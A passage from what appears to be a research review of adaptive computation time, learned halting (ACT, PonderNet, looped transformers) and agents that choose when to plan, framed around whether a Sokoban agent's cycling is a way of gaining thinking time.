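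Pairs of levels could show whether the agent cycles more when the puzzle is harder. Both levels in a pair would have the same layout around the player and the nearest boxes, but one would have an extra wall further away that made the order of the pushes important. Pacing predicts more cycles on the harder level. Warming up and general reluctance predict little difference, because the blank state, the first available moves and the risk of the nearest push would be almost the same. In their blog post, Taufeeque and colleagues say that the agent paces on harder levels, but they don't compare how often it cycles on easier and harder ones.

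A second set of pairs could differ only in the length of a corridor, since a longer corridor adds squares to a route but no decisions. If the agent stalls while signals travel along a route, it should cycle more when the corridor is longer. If it stalls while choosing between routes, the extra length should affect cycling less.

Giving up and postponing are easier to test because the network already outputs an estimate of its future return at every step. Researchers could check that estimate at the start of each cycle. Values near or below −3 would support these explanations. If the estimates are usually well above zero, neither can explain much of the early cycling.

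Counting early cycles in the memoryless ResNet would help establish how often loops arise by chance. Taufeeque and colleagues write in their main text that the ResNet almost never performs cycles, and in an appendix that it cannot pace because it has no state. They give no number in either place. The appendix claim is true by definition if pacing means gaining computation, but a memoryless agent can still walk in a circle.

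Loops hurt the ResNet so much, though, that its loop count would probably underestimate how often a recurrent agent loops by accident. A better comparison would use several DRCs that differ only in how many ticks they run per move. All of them would have memory, so a short loop would be about equally harmless to each. If the agents walk in circles to get more ticks, those that run more ticks per move should do it less. Accidental loops should depend much less on the number of ticks, at least among agents that play equally well.

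## Networks with a built-in halting mechanism

The Sokoban agent can get more computation only by making another move, but other networks can run a variable number of internal steps before they answer. These networks need a rule for when to stop, and training has to discourage them from running too long.

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the design that most later ones build on. Most of these networks learn from examples with known answers, so training can compare each output directly with the right one without waiting for a reward.

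### Adaptive computation time

An ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden state once for each input. With adaptive computation time, or ACT, it can update several times on the same input, using the same weights each time. An extra output, the halting unit, emits a score between 0 and 1 after every update. For each input, the procedure is as follows:

1. The network updates its hidden state and produces an intermediate output and a halting score.
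2. If the scores so far add up to at least 1 − ε, the network stops. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without this small allowance it would always need at least two updates, because a single score never quite reaches 1.
3. If the sum is lower, the network updates again on the same input.
4. Once it has stopped, it outputs a weighted average of the intermediate outputs. It carries the same weighted average of its intermediate hidden states forward to the next input.

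The number of updates on the input at position t is N(t). Each step's weight in the average is its halting score, except that the last step gets whatever weight is left over. This is the remainder:

R(t) = 1 − (the sum of all scores before the last one).

Suppose the halting scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 0.5 after two steps and 1.1 after three, so the network stops after the third step and N(t) is 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the intermediate outputs are 1, 2 and 4, the final output is 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.8.

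The ponder cost of this input is N(t) + R(t), or 3.5. Training minimizes

prediction error + τ × (the sum of the ponder costs over all inputs),

where τ is the time penalty. If τ were zero, Graves notes, the network would tend to ponder every input for as long as possible. With a positive τ, an extra step has to reduce the error by enough to make up for the penalty, much like the break-even condition for a wasted move in Sokoban.

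Step 4 uses an average instead of only the latest answer because the average changes smoothly with the halting scores, so training can adjust the halting unit. The number of steps is a whole number, and a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves it the same, so using only the latest answer would give no indication of which way to adjust the halting unit. The method assumes that a blend of several hidden states is also a meaningful hidden state. Graves expected this assumption to matter less as training went on, because the averaging weight tends to concentrate on a single step.

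### When the networks ponder longer

Graves tried ACT on four synthetic tasks and on text, training 20 networks for each value of τ. In the parity task, the network receives up to 64 bits at once and has to tell whether the number of ones is odd. Networks without ACT got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits. When τ was too high, the networks took about the same number of steps on every input and failed on the harder ones.

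In the addition task, the networks that used the least computation took about one extra step for each extra digit, as a person doing long addition would. ACT improved sorting less, reducing the error rate from about 12% to about 6%, and the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation as those without ACT. They took most of their steps near the end of the list, when they had nearly all the numbers to compare.

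The logic task didn't follow this pattern. The network had to apply a chain of one to ten logic gates, such as AND and OR, to a pair of bits. Ponder time rose with the length of the chain between five and ten gates, but it was also surprisingly high on the easiest inputs. Some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, so a long ponder time on this task doesn't mean the problem was hard. Graves suspects the networks learned one method for short chains and another for long ones.

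On Wikipedia text, predicted one character at a time, ACT made little difference to accuracy. The networks spent extra steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops, perhaps to prepare a prediction of the next word or clause. They didn't spend extra steps on random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict, but more computation can't improve a guess about a random digit. Ponder time on text therefore seems to depend on how much the extra steps are likely to help, now or later in the sequence, rather than on how uncertain the network is.

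### Problems with the ponder cost

The results depend heavily on τ, which the experimenter has to choose by trial and error. Graves called this a weakness of the method. In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) trained ACT on parity with 20 values of τ between 0 and 0.02. They found that only a few values worked and that results varied widely between repeated runs. All of these values except zero lie in the range where Graves had reported average errors below 5%. The two groups trained their networks differently, so ACT seems to be sensitive to other details of training as well as to τ.

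The ponder cost also gives training a misleading signal, because it jumps whenever the number of steps changes. Suppose the first halting score is 0.689 and the second is 0.3. Their sum is 0.989, just short of the threshold, so the network takes a third step. The remainder is 0.011 and the ponder cost is 3.011. If the first score rises to 0.690, the network stops after two steps, the remainder is 0.31 and the ponder cost drops to 2.31.

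Training can't account for a jump like this, so Graves treats N(t) as fixed and reduces only R(t). In the example with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, raising either of the first two scores by 0.1 lowers the ponder cost by 0.1, while changing the last one does nothing. Training therefore pushes all the earlier scores up at the same rate, without accounting for how much removing a whole step would lower the ponder cost. Banino and colleagues call the result a biased gradient, meaning that training adjusts the network in a direction that is systematically off.

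A more obvious choice would be to treat each score as a probability of stopping and penalize the expected number of steps, which changes smoothly. When Graves tried this, the networks learned to avoid the penalty while still running for many steps. They set the first score just below the threshold, kept the following scores at zero, and then stopped with a high score many steps later. Read as a probability, the first score implied that they almost always stopped after one step, so the penalty was low. The late outputs had little weight in the average, but the networks made them so large that they dominated it.

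In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) treated the number of steps as a hidden random variable with a prior (a probability distribution fixed in advance) that favored stopping early. They showed that ACT can be seen as a rough approximation to such a model. On image classification, their version matched ACT's trade-off between speed and accuracy.

### PonderNet

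Banino and colleagues also made halting probabilistic, and changed what training measures. In PonderNet, the halting unit gives the probability of stopping at the current step if the network hasn't stopped already. If λₙ is this probability at step n, the overall probability of stopping at step n is

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

With the same three scores as before, the network stops at step one with probability 0.2, at step two with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and at step three with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. It continues past step three with the remaining probability of 0.224. ACT always takes exactly three steps with these scores. A trained PonderNet makes a random draw at each step to decide whether to stop and outputs the prediction from the step where it stops.

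During training, ACT scores the weighted average of the network's predictions, so equally weighted predictions of 2 and 6 would count as perfect if the right answer were 4. PonderNet scores each prediction separately and averages the errors, weighted by pₙ. Each step therefore has to produce a usable answer, and making late outputs very large no longer helps.

PonderNet replaces the ponder cost with a penalty for departing from a prior on the number of steps. The prior is a geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. If that chance is 0.2, the prior gives one step a probability of 0.2, two steps 0.16 and three steps 0.128, and the average is five steps. This chance is easier to choose than τ because it corresponds to an expected number of steps. The prior also gives every number of steps some probability, which encourages the network to vary its number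 of steps during training.

On parity, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and took fewer steps. The choice of prior mattered little, except that a prior of about one step was too short. With a prior average of ten steps, the networks learned to use about three. After training on vectors with 1 to 48 nonzero entries, PonderNet was almost perfect on vectors with 49 to 96 and increased its steps from about three to five. ACT did no better than guessing on these longer inputs, but it may have been at a disadvantage, since it was already unreliable on ordinary parity in these experiments.

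A transformer with PonderNet solved all 20 of the simple question-answering tasks in bAbI. So did the Universal Transformer, an earlier network with the same architecture that uses ACT. Banino and colleagues report that PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161. Their average errors, 0.15% and 0.29%, varied too much between runs to show which network was more accurate. In a third task, the network had to infer that two pictures belong together because each had appeared with the same third picture. PonderNet got 97.9% right and the Universal Transformer 85.6%, while MEMO, a network designed for the task, got 98.3%.

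### Fixed against adaptive computation

ACT gives the network more steps and lets the number of steps vary from one input to the next. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto, 2018) separated these two changes with Repeat-RNN, a network that has no halting unit and processes each input a set number of times. The DRC also uses a fixed number of steps, with three ticks per move.

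The researchers counted a task as solved once accuracy reached 98%:

| Network | Average steps per input | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, best ACT setting | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity, two fixed steps | 2 | 22,000 |
| Addition, best ACT setting | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition, three fixed steps | 3 | 997,000 |
| Addition, five fixed steps | 5 | 514,000 |

Networks with one step solved neither task, and two fixed steps weren't enough for addition. Networks with a suitable fixed number of steps learned both tasks faster than ACT. Fojo and colleagues also write that these networks needed fewer repetitions than ACT, which is true for addition but not quite for parity, where ACT averaged slightly under two repetitions.

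This suggests that much of the benefit Graves found came from the extra steps themselves. But two synthetic tasks can't show that varying the number of steps is useless. In parity, two steps are enough for every input, so an adaptive network can save almost no computation. The researchers also had to find the right number of repetitions for each task, as ACT's users have to find τ, and too many made training unstable. They don't know why repeating an input helps. The network may gradually refine an estimate, or it may only benefit from having more layers of computation.

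### Mazes larger than those seen in training

Adaptive time should be more useful when the test problems are harder than the training problems, because then nobody can choose the right number of steps in advance. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) tested this by adding ACT to convolutional recurrent networks similar to the DRC. The networks had to mark the route through a picture of a maze. The researchers trained them on 9 by 9 and 15 by 15 mazes, then tested them on larger ones without further training.

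The best network, LocRNN, solved 86.8% of 19 by 19 mazes and 50.0% of 25 by 25 mazes, where a single wrong pixel counted as a failure. ConvGRU, a more standard recurrent network with ACT, solved 75.1% and 46.9%. Both took more steps on mazes with longer routes, and more on the new mazes than on the shorter ones from training.

The same pattern appeared in a task where the network must decide whether two dots lie on the same dashed curve. LocRNN typically took four to six steps on curves of nine segments, and nine steps on most curves of 21 or 24 segments. Its training curves had at most 18 segments, but it was right on 92.9% of the 21-segment curves and 85.8% of the 24-segment curves.

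A simpler rule, halting once the hidden state has nearly stopped changing, also helped on the mazes. With it, another recurrent network, hConvGRU, solved 50.3% of the 19 by 19 mazes, compared with 16.2% when it ran for as many steps as in training. Both networks with ACT did even better, but they differ from hConvGRU in more than the stopping rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learned halting. On the curve task, the simpler rule didn't work at all for the longer curves.

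More computation steps don't always let a network solve longer problems. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a network sees successive states of a row of 20 cells that change according to a hidden rule, and has to predict the row one to four time steps ahead. A small four-layer transformer predicted one time step with 95% accuracy, two with 40%, and three or four with less than 25%. Adding ACT improved the two-step predictions but not the longer ones. Training the transformer to write out every intermediate state instead raised its accuracy above 90%, even at four time steps.

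The ACT network could in principle have applied the rule once per internal step, but it never learned to. The LSTM that gained nothing from waiting in Sokoban may have had the same problem.

### Learned halting in language models

Recent work on halting mostly concerns looped transformers, language models that run the same block of layers several times for each token (a word or part of a word). *LT2* (2026) still uses Graves's rule, with the same ε of 0.01. Other papers use PonderNet's halting probabilities. The aim is usually to save computation by letting easy tokens stop early.

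Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found that the halting unit's predictions can be a poor guide to how long a network runs. They trained models of four sizes, each allowed up to eight passes through the block. On average, the halting units predicted fewer than four passes per token, but the tokens went through 7.6 to 7.9. The models stopped a token only once its stopping probabilities added up to 90%. If the unit gives the eighth pass a probability of 18%, the first seven add up to only 82%, so the token runs through all eight.

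Stopping tokens sooner made these models much worse. Like ACT, they were trained on a weighted average of hidden states, so no single state had to support a good prediction. Scoring each pass separately, as PonderNet does, fixed this only when Wu and colleagues also used a strong prior toward stopping early. With a weak prior, the halting unit gave most of the weight to late passes, so training mainly improved those passes.

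Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, traced poor results to the same double role of the halting probabilities, which determine when the model stops and, during training, how much each pass contributes to the loss. They tested this on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Their learned halting units stopped later on longer expressions, but no model that used them reached 99% accuracy. A model trained with fixed weights on the passes, which stopped as soon as it was confident enough in its answer, reached 99% with about 1.5 passes on average.

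Popescu and colleagues froze the fixed-weight model and trained a new halting unit on top, which worked well. A new unit didn't help when they froze a model that had originally been trained together with its halting unit. So a halting unit can learn when to stop, but training it jointly with the model can damage the model's computation.

They also compared the halting units of Ouro, a family of released language models, with simple rules based on confidence or on how much the hidden state was still changing. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of twelve comparisons and used fewer passes in seven, but the differences were mostly small. They also picked the best of several rules for each comparison, although they did so on separate data.

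*RecurTrace* (2026) reports a clearer success for learned halting. On MathQA, a set of math problems, its model answered 1,366 of 2,400 questions correctly, compared with 1,313 for the best fixed number of passes at the same average depth. The gain is 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.6). The halting unit learned to imitate an oracle that compared the loss on the answer at different depths, which gave it a more direct training signal about when to continue than a ponder cost does.

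Wu and colleagues tested whether a model gives its extra passes to the right tokens. They recorded how many passes each token received, then shuffled these numbers among the tokens and ran the model again. The total computation stayed the same, but an easy token might now get the passes meant for a hard one. Shuffling removed about two fifths of the model's advantage over a comparison model that had no halting unit and ran for the same average number of passes. The rest came from the model's better general ability to cope with few passes, which was partly due to how the comparison model had been trained. When the researchers retrained the comparison model on fewer passes, the advantage shrank to about a third of its original size, and most of what was left came from giving extra passes to the right tokens.

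Even a good allocation may not save much time in practice. When a server generates 32 texts together, each round lasts until the slowest token has finished. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, tokens stopped after 2.8 passes on average, but a round took 4.4 passes. With rounds that long, the model lost almost all of its advantage over the model without a halting unit.

### Ponder time and pacing as evidence

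A halting unit makes it easier to measure how a network allocates time. With such a unit, the experimenter can count the steps for every input, but has to infer the Sokoban agent's use of time from walks that may have other causes. If a network with ACT takes eight steps on one maze and five on another, the three extra steps cannot be an accident of navigation.

Pondering by such a network is little evidence of planning, because its designers built the mechanism in and training would increase its use as far as the time penalty allowed. The variation in the number of steps between inputs is more informative. Pacing would be more surprising than pondering, since nobody gave the Sokoban agent a way to get extra thinking time and its rewards discourage wasted moves.

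Neither measure shows what the network does during the extra steps. Graves's networks took more steps to count bits and add digits, tasks that involve no future actions to plan. Even in mazes, where planning is a natural explanation, a longer route may take more steps only because information has further to travel. In LocRNN and ConvGRU, each step enlarges the area of the image that can influence a given point. A network that only filled in dead ends would also take more steps on longer routes.

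To find out whether a halting network plans, researchers would have to look inside it, as they did with the Sokoban agent. In a maze network, they could train a probe to read the route from the hidden state after each step and check whether the network stops once the route is complete. They could then erase part of the route from the hidden state just before the network would normally stop. If the halting unit responds to whether the plan is complete, the network should keep running until it has filled the gap. This would test for planning much more directly than correlating the number of steps with maze size.

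Researchers could apply Wu and colleagues' shuffling test to pacing. They could take a Sokoban agent that has a NOOP, record how often it waits on each level, then disable the NOOP and give the agent thinking steps at the start of each level instead. In one run, each level would get as many steps as the agent had waited there. In another, the researchers would shuffle these numbers among the levels. If the agent solves more levels in the first run, it tends to wait where waiting helps. If it solves the same number in both, its waiting is probably a general habit that helps only on average. The agent might still walk in circles to make up for missing time, so the researchers would need to count its cycles in both runs.

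## Agents trained to choose between thinking and acting

A halting unit controls how long a network processes an input, but the input doesn't change in the meantime and the network has no other actions available. An agent in a game has a harder choice, because it could use its planning time to move instead. Several research groups have built agents that explicitly choose at each step whether to act or plan, and planning uses up time or reward.

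The log records every plan these agents make, so we don't have to infer planning from behavior such as walking in circles. We can see how these agents allocate time when we know they are planning, and compare that with the Sokoban agent's cycles.

### Imagined walks through a maze

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a small recurrent network to collect rewards in a 4 by 4 maze. Each episode lasts 20 simulated seconds. The agent sees the walls but not the goal, so it first has to explore. Once it finds the goal, it is moved to a random square and has to find its way back, as many times as it can before time runs out. Each return to the goal is called a trial.

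At every step the agent can move in one of four directions or carry out a rollout, which is an imagined walk:

1. The network picks a move from its own policy, using the same probabilities as for a real move.
2. A world model, which the network learned during training, predicts the square this move would lead to.
3. The network picks the next imagined move from there, and continues until it imagines reaching the goal or has made eight moves.
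4. The agent is still on its original square. At the next step it receives the list of imagined moves as an extra input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal.

A rollout takes 120 milliseconds and a real move takes 400. An agent that never plans can make 50 moves in an episode, and every ten rollouts reduce that number by three. Rollouts have no other downside, since there is no step penalty or discounting. They also reveal nothing new about the maze, because the world model uses only information the network already has.

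Jensen and colleagues didn't tell the agent when to plan. After eight million training episodes, it chose a rollout at about 30% of its steps, or roughly 11% of its time. It used more rollouts early in a trial and when it was far from the goal.

The timing is more informative here than in Sokoban because each episode contains many trials, and the network's hidden state is blank only at the start of the episode. The agent plans more at the start of every trial, which a network still warming up from a blank state can't explain. In Sokoban, the hidden state is blank at the start of every level, so it is hard to tell planning from warming up.

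### What a rollout changes

Jensen and colleagues measured the benefit of rollouts by waiting until the agent had found the goal once, forcing it to carry out a set number of rollouts, and then letting it return to the goal without any more. The agent needed fewer moves the more rollouts it had made, up to at least 15. It also became more certain about which way to go.

This test resembles the one with free thinking steps in Sokoban, but it adds a control in which the researchers deleted the results of the rollouts. The network then ran for just as long but got no information about where its imagined walks led, and its performance improved much less. Extra running time alone therefore did little for this network, whereas the Sokoban network solves more levels when given only extra ticks on the same picture. The maze network had a separate tool for planning, so training probably put less pressure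 on it to develop plans inside its hidden state.

A further test compared imagined walks (rollouts) that reached the goal with ones that didn't. The researchers kept the agent in the same state and sampled rollouts until they had one of each kind, so that only the rollout differed. The agent was more likely to make the rollout's first move if the rollout had succeeded, and less likely to if it had failed.

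By this report's definitions, the agent clearly generates and evaluates plans, which are two of the three parts of search. It is less clear whether it does the third, choosing the best of several plans. Jensen and colleagues think each rollout shifts the hidden state so that the next imagined walk tends to be better, and that the network doesn't remember several walks and compare them. They didn't test this directly.

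The agent is also less likely to run another rollout after a successful one, so it stops planning partly because of how its plan turned out. Researchers have not yet found this kind of signal in the Sokoban agent.

When the researchers blocked rollouts, the agent collected fewer rewards. This drop is expected because the agent had learned to rely on rollouts, and it doesn't show that an agent trained without them would have done worse. A better test kept the number of rollouts in each episode the same but moved them to random times. Performance fell again, so the agent had been planning at moments when planning helped. Nobody has published a comparable result for the Sokoban agent's cycles.

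### People and rats in similar mazes

Jensen and colleagues also had people play the maze game online and analyzed the results of 94 of them. They estimated how long each person thought before a move by subtracting the time that person needed just to see the screen and press a key from the response time. They estimated that baseline from episodes in which the screen showed the best route, so nobody had to plan.

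People thought longest before the first move of a trial and when they were far from the goal, as the agent did. Their thinking times were about 50 milliseconds longer on average.

The match is much weaker for individual moves. The researchers made the agent follow each person's route and recorded how likely it was to start a rollout at every new square. This probability had a correlation of 0.19 with the person's thinking time. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly, at 0.27. With the effect of distance removed, the agent's correlation fell to 0.07, which is reliably above zero but explains only about 0.5% of the remaining variation. Single response times are noisy, so no model could have come close to a perfect correlation. But most of the agreement seems to arise because both people and the agent plan more when they are further from the goal.

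The researchers also compared the rollouts with recordings from three rats. When a rat stands still, cells in its hippocampus that normally mark its position sometimes fire in sequence, as if the rat were walking along a route. The rat's next move matched the first replayed move 62% of the time when the replay reached the goal without crossing a wall, and 40% of the time for other replays. The rat may already have been heading that way before the replay, so this doesn't prove that replays guide its choices.

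The rats did not pause for longer when the goal was further away. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this is because the experiment made them wait several seconds anyway, so they could plan without any extra delay. If that's right, we can learn about planning from pauses only when the agent loses something by pausing, as the Sokoban agent does.

### Why the maze agent plans at all

An agent with enough experience and capacity could react perfectly without planning, as Hanna and Corrado proved for their model. Jensen and colleagues looked at limits on both capacity and experience. They trained networks with 60, 80 and 100 units and found that the smaller ones often used more rollouts. Networks of every size also planned more at the start of training and gradually relied more on immediate reactions.

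The researchers suspect that lack of experience is a major reason animals plan. There are about 270 million possible versions of the maze task, and the agent's eight million training episodes covered only about 3% of them. Learning the right reaction to each version separately would take far too long, but a rollout works in any maze that the world model can predict.

### Choosing what to compute

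The maze agent decides how much to plan, but it has only one kind of computation. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents that also decide what to think about. These agents have mental actions as well as ordinary ones. A mental action leaves the world unchanged, slightly lowers the reward, and sends a query to a separate module, which returns a piece of information at the next step.

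In the simplest task, the agent chooses between two or three snacks without knowing how much each is worth. It can query a snack to estimate its value, but the estimates are so noisy that the agent learns little from a single query. Each query loses it 0.005 points if it stays with the same snack and 0.12 if it switches to another, so it has to weigh the penalty for another query against the risk of choosing badly.

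People had done the same task in earlier experiments while a camera tracked their eyes. Chen and colleagues treat a look at a snack as the human counterpart of a query. The agent learned two habits that also appear in the human data:

- It tends to turn to snacks that it has queried less, whose values are still uncertain.
- With three snacks, it soon stops querying the worst one and concentrates on the other two.

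Both habits follow from the value of computation, because a query is useful only if it might change the choice. Suppose the agent estimates the values of the snacks at 6, 5 and 1. One more query could easily reverse the order of the first two, but the agent would choose the third only after several very favorable results.

Nobody programmed these habits into the network or gave it formulas for updating its estimates. Still, a linear probe could almost perfectly decode from its hidden state the estimates an ideal statistician would make from the same queries, and how certain each should be.

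Close decisions also produce more switching between options. In an earlier experiment, macaques chose between two pictures that stood for different rewards. Recorded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, alternated between representing the value of one picture and that of the other. Chen and colleagues found the same alternation in their agent. In both the macaques and the agent, switches were more frequent when the rejected option was valuable and less frequent when the chosen one was.

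### Querying a decision tree

Their most relevant task for Sokoban is a planning problem. The agent starts at the top of a tree with 11 states, moves down by choosing one of two branches at a time, and collects the reward or loss at every state it passes. Before it moves, it can query any state for its reward and connections. Each query deducts 0.24 points, compared with rewards between −8 and 8. The agent ends the planning phase with a special action, after which it can only move.

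People had faced the same trees on a screen that showed a state's reward only while they looked at it. Chen and colleagues compared the order of their looks with the order of the agent's queries:

| | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Favor states near the start | yes | yes |
| Move on to a child or sibling of the last state | yes | yes |
| Go back to its parent more than chance would predict | yes | no |
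| Favor new states at the end of promising paths | yes | yes |
| Look again at states that lead to good results | yes | yes |

The preference for promising paths is the strongest sign of planning. Suppose one path has yielded 4 and 2 points so far and another has yielded −8. An agent that only collected information would be equally likely to look further down either path. Both the people and the agents tended to continue with the better one, and the agents' preference grew stronger when the task penalized queries more heavily.

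The agent's queries also changed its choices in a sensible way. When a query revealed a good reward, the agent became more likely to choose that state and the parent that leads to it. When a query revealed a loss, the agent became less likely to choose that state, but not its parent. This is optimistic but often correct, because the agent can avoid the loss by taking the parent's other branch. But even when both branches were bad, the agent did not become less likely to choose the parent, as it should have.

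Some of the agreement with people comes from the design. The agent could query a state only after querying its parent, so it had to begin near the top. The rewards were hidden, so each query gave the agent new information. The researchers concede that gathering information plays a large part in this task. The Sokoban agent always sees the whole board, so it can't use extra time to gather information.

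Their last task avoids the problem of hidden information on a screen. People memorized a loop of nine objects, then decided whether to accept an offer whose value depended on how many suitable objects came before a stopping point. The agent learned to query the loop one object at a time, in order, and did so in 97% of cases. But the researchers penalized it for querying objects off the path during the first quarter of training, so it didn't learn this order entirely on its own.

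### When the world doesn't wait

The maze agent loses time while it plans, but the maze stays the same. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) studies games that keep changing while the agent plans, so an excellent move may be useless by the time the agent finds it. In Pac-Man the ghosts keep moving, in Tetris the piece keeps falling, and in Snake the snake keeps moving forward.

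The agent has three parts. The planner is a strong AlphaZero-style program. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and focuses mostly on the promising ones. The reflex policy is the planner's neural network without the search, and it outputs a move in about two milliseconds. The gate is a small network that sets how long the planner may run.

The gate looks at the game, at some of the planner's internal features and at the planner's estimate of how well things are going. It then picks a budget k of one to four frames. If it picks four, this happens:

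1. The planner starts searching from the current position.
2. For three frames, the reflex policy controls the game.
3. The search takes these three moves into account, so that it plans for the position in which its answer will arrive.
4. On the fourth frame, the agent plays the move the planner has found, and the gate chooses again.

The planner runs 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate decides, so a budget of four doesn't use more computation overall than a budget of one. It puts 128 simulations into one move and none into the three before it, while a budget of one puts 32 into each of the four. Any difference in score therefore has to come from when the agent thinks.

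Muppidi and colleagues trained the gate by reinforcement learning and left the planner unchanged. The gate's only reward is the score, with no artificial penalty for planning. After a budget of k frames, later rewards are discounted by γᵏ, just as they are for the Sokoban agent after a pause of k steps.

They also tested two board games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, in which the board doesn't change while a player thinks, but the player's clock runs down. The gate chooses among four simulation counts, from 2 to 128 in Hex and from 16 to 96 in Go. A player who runs out of time has to continue with the reflex policy.

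| Game | Best fixed budget | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex (expected score) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate did better than every fixed budget in all five games. Its advantage was about 10% in Pac-Man and Snake and 65% in Tetris. In the board games it also did better than simple rules such as spending most of the time in the middle of the game. The gate also performed well when the three action games ran on one graphics processor and the planner on another, so that the game actually continued during the search.

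In Tetris, the gate's budget depends mostly on how full the board is. The gate chooses the shortest budget almost only on nearly empty boards, where most placements are fine, and longer ones when the stack is about 12 rows high and a bad placement does more damage. It never chooses three frames, even though that is the best budget for an agent that has to use the same one every time, which suggests that the best fixed budget can be a poor choice for every individual decision.

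In Snake, the gate plans for longer when the snake has few safe ways to continue. It chooses three frames 3.2% of the time overall but 13.5% of the time just after the snake has eaten, when its longer body makes it easier to get trapped.

The result for Pac-Man is the opposite. According to the researchers' analysis, the gate reacts at once when a ghost is close and uses its longest planning budget when the ghosts are far away, although one of the paper's captions says that it plans deeply in dangerous states. The reflex policy controls the agent while it plans, which is riskiest when a ghost is nearby. So an agent that plans well may think least when the danger is greatest, provided that the danger is also urgent.

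This can't happen in Sokoban, where nothing on the board moves unless the agent moves it, so the agent can avoid a push that would make the level unsolvable just as easily ten steps later.

### When to call a planner

Agents like AlphaZero usually learn without any penalty for the time and computation they use. Wang notes in *Dynamic Thinker* that designers normally set the balance between performance and computation themselves, with crude settings or hand-written rules. Muppidi and colleagues describe the Dynamic Thinker agent as instead deciding for itself when to imagine other courses of action. It uses a learned world model, whereas their own planner needs a perfect simulator.

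Labiosa and Hanna (2026) tested a simpler choice in *When to Plan*, using tasks that included a small version of Sokoban. Their agent can follow a reactive policy for one move or call a planner that works out a whole sequence of moves. The reactive policy learned by imitating the planner on half of the layouts, so it is good on those and often bad on the rest. The planner is reliable on all of them but takes time. The agent loses one point for each move it makes and a further 0.5k points for each plan of k moves, so it loses 5 points making a ten-move plan and 10 carrying it out.

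A separate network, the meta-policy, chooses between reacting and making a short, medium or long plan. Its inputs are the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty, for the present decision and the three before it. They don't include the board. The reactive policy consists of four networks, and the uncertainty measure is high if they disagree or don't clearly favor one action.

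| Task | Meta-policy | Always react | Best fixed plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push (small Sokoban) | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 |
| Fetch (robot arm) | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 |

The figures are average returns, so numbers closer to zero are better. The meta-policy did best in every task, though only narrowly in DoorKey and Navigation.

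Box Push is a 6 by 6 grid with three boxes, and it is the only one of the five tasks with mistakes that can't be undone. Always making short plans gave a return of −306.1 there, far worse than not planning. A short plan doesn't reach far enough ahead to solve the puzzle, but it still takes time to make, and the agent then carries it out to the end. The meta-policy never chose short or medium plans. It chose to react 44% of the time and to make a long plan 56% of the time.

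Labiosa and Hanna take this as a sign that the meta-policy avoids quick reactions where a mistake would be fatal. They may be right, but the reactive policy knew half of the layouts, so a meta-policy that planned on unfamiliar layouts and reacted on familiar ones could have a similar split. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the meta-policy plans more just before a dangerous push than elsewhere in the same level.

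The meta-policy's inputs fit the second reading quite well. Without the measure of uncertainty, its return in Box Push fell from −24.3 to −73.9, and without the record of earlier decisions it fell to −110.7. Both inputs help the meta-policy detect when the reactive policy can't handle a situation, and neither describes the boxes.

When the researchers raised the penalty for planning, the agent planned less often, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. When they let the reactive policy keep learning from the planner's solutions, the agent relied on that policy more and more until it stopped planning. Hanna and Corrado predicted this temporary kind of thinking, in which planning produces the experience that later makes planning unnecessary.

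The paper also cites Orenstein and colleagues (2025), who save computation in a different way, by having an agent repeat an action for several steps without making a new decision at each one.

### Language-model agents

A language model plans more literally, by writing the plan down. Many agents built on language models write some reasoning before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning When to Plan* whether this is too much reasoning.

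The researchers first tested Llama-3.3-70B without training it. It played Crafter, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, and a game in which it explored a network of connected points but saw only its surroundings. They had it write a new plan at every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on, or never. In both games it did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency.

Too much planning can hurt an agent as well as too little, even though the games wait while it plans. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to instability, because an agent that makes a new plan at every step may keep switching plans. In the exploration game, the agent that always planned also retraced its steps the most. Longer texts may also make it harder for the model to find the important information.

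The language-model agent seems to go back and forth because it plans too often, while under the pacing hypothesis the Sokoban agent does so because it hasn't planned enough. The two behaviors might look much the same in a game log.

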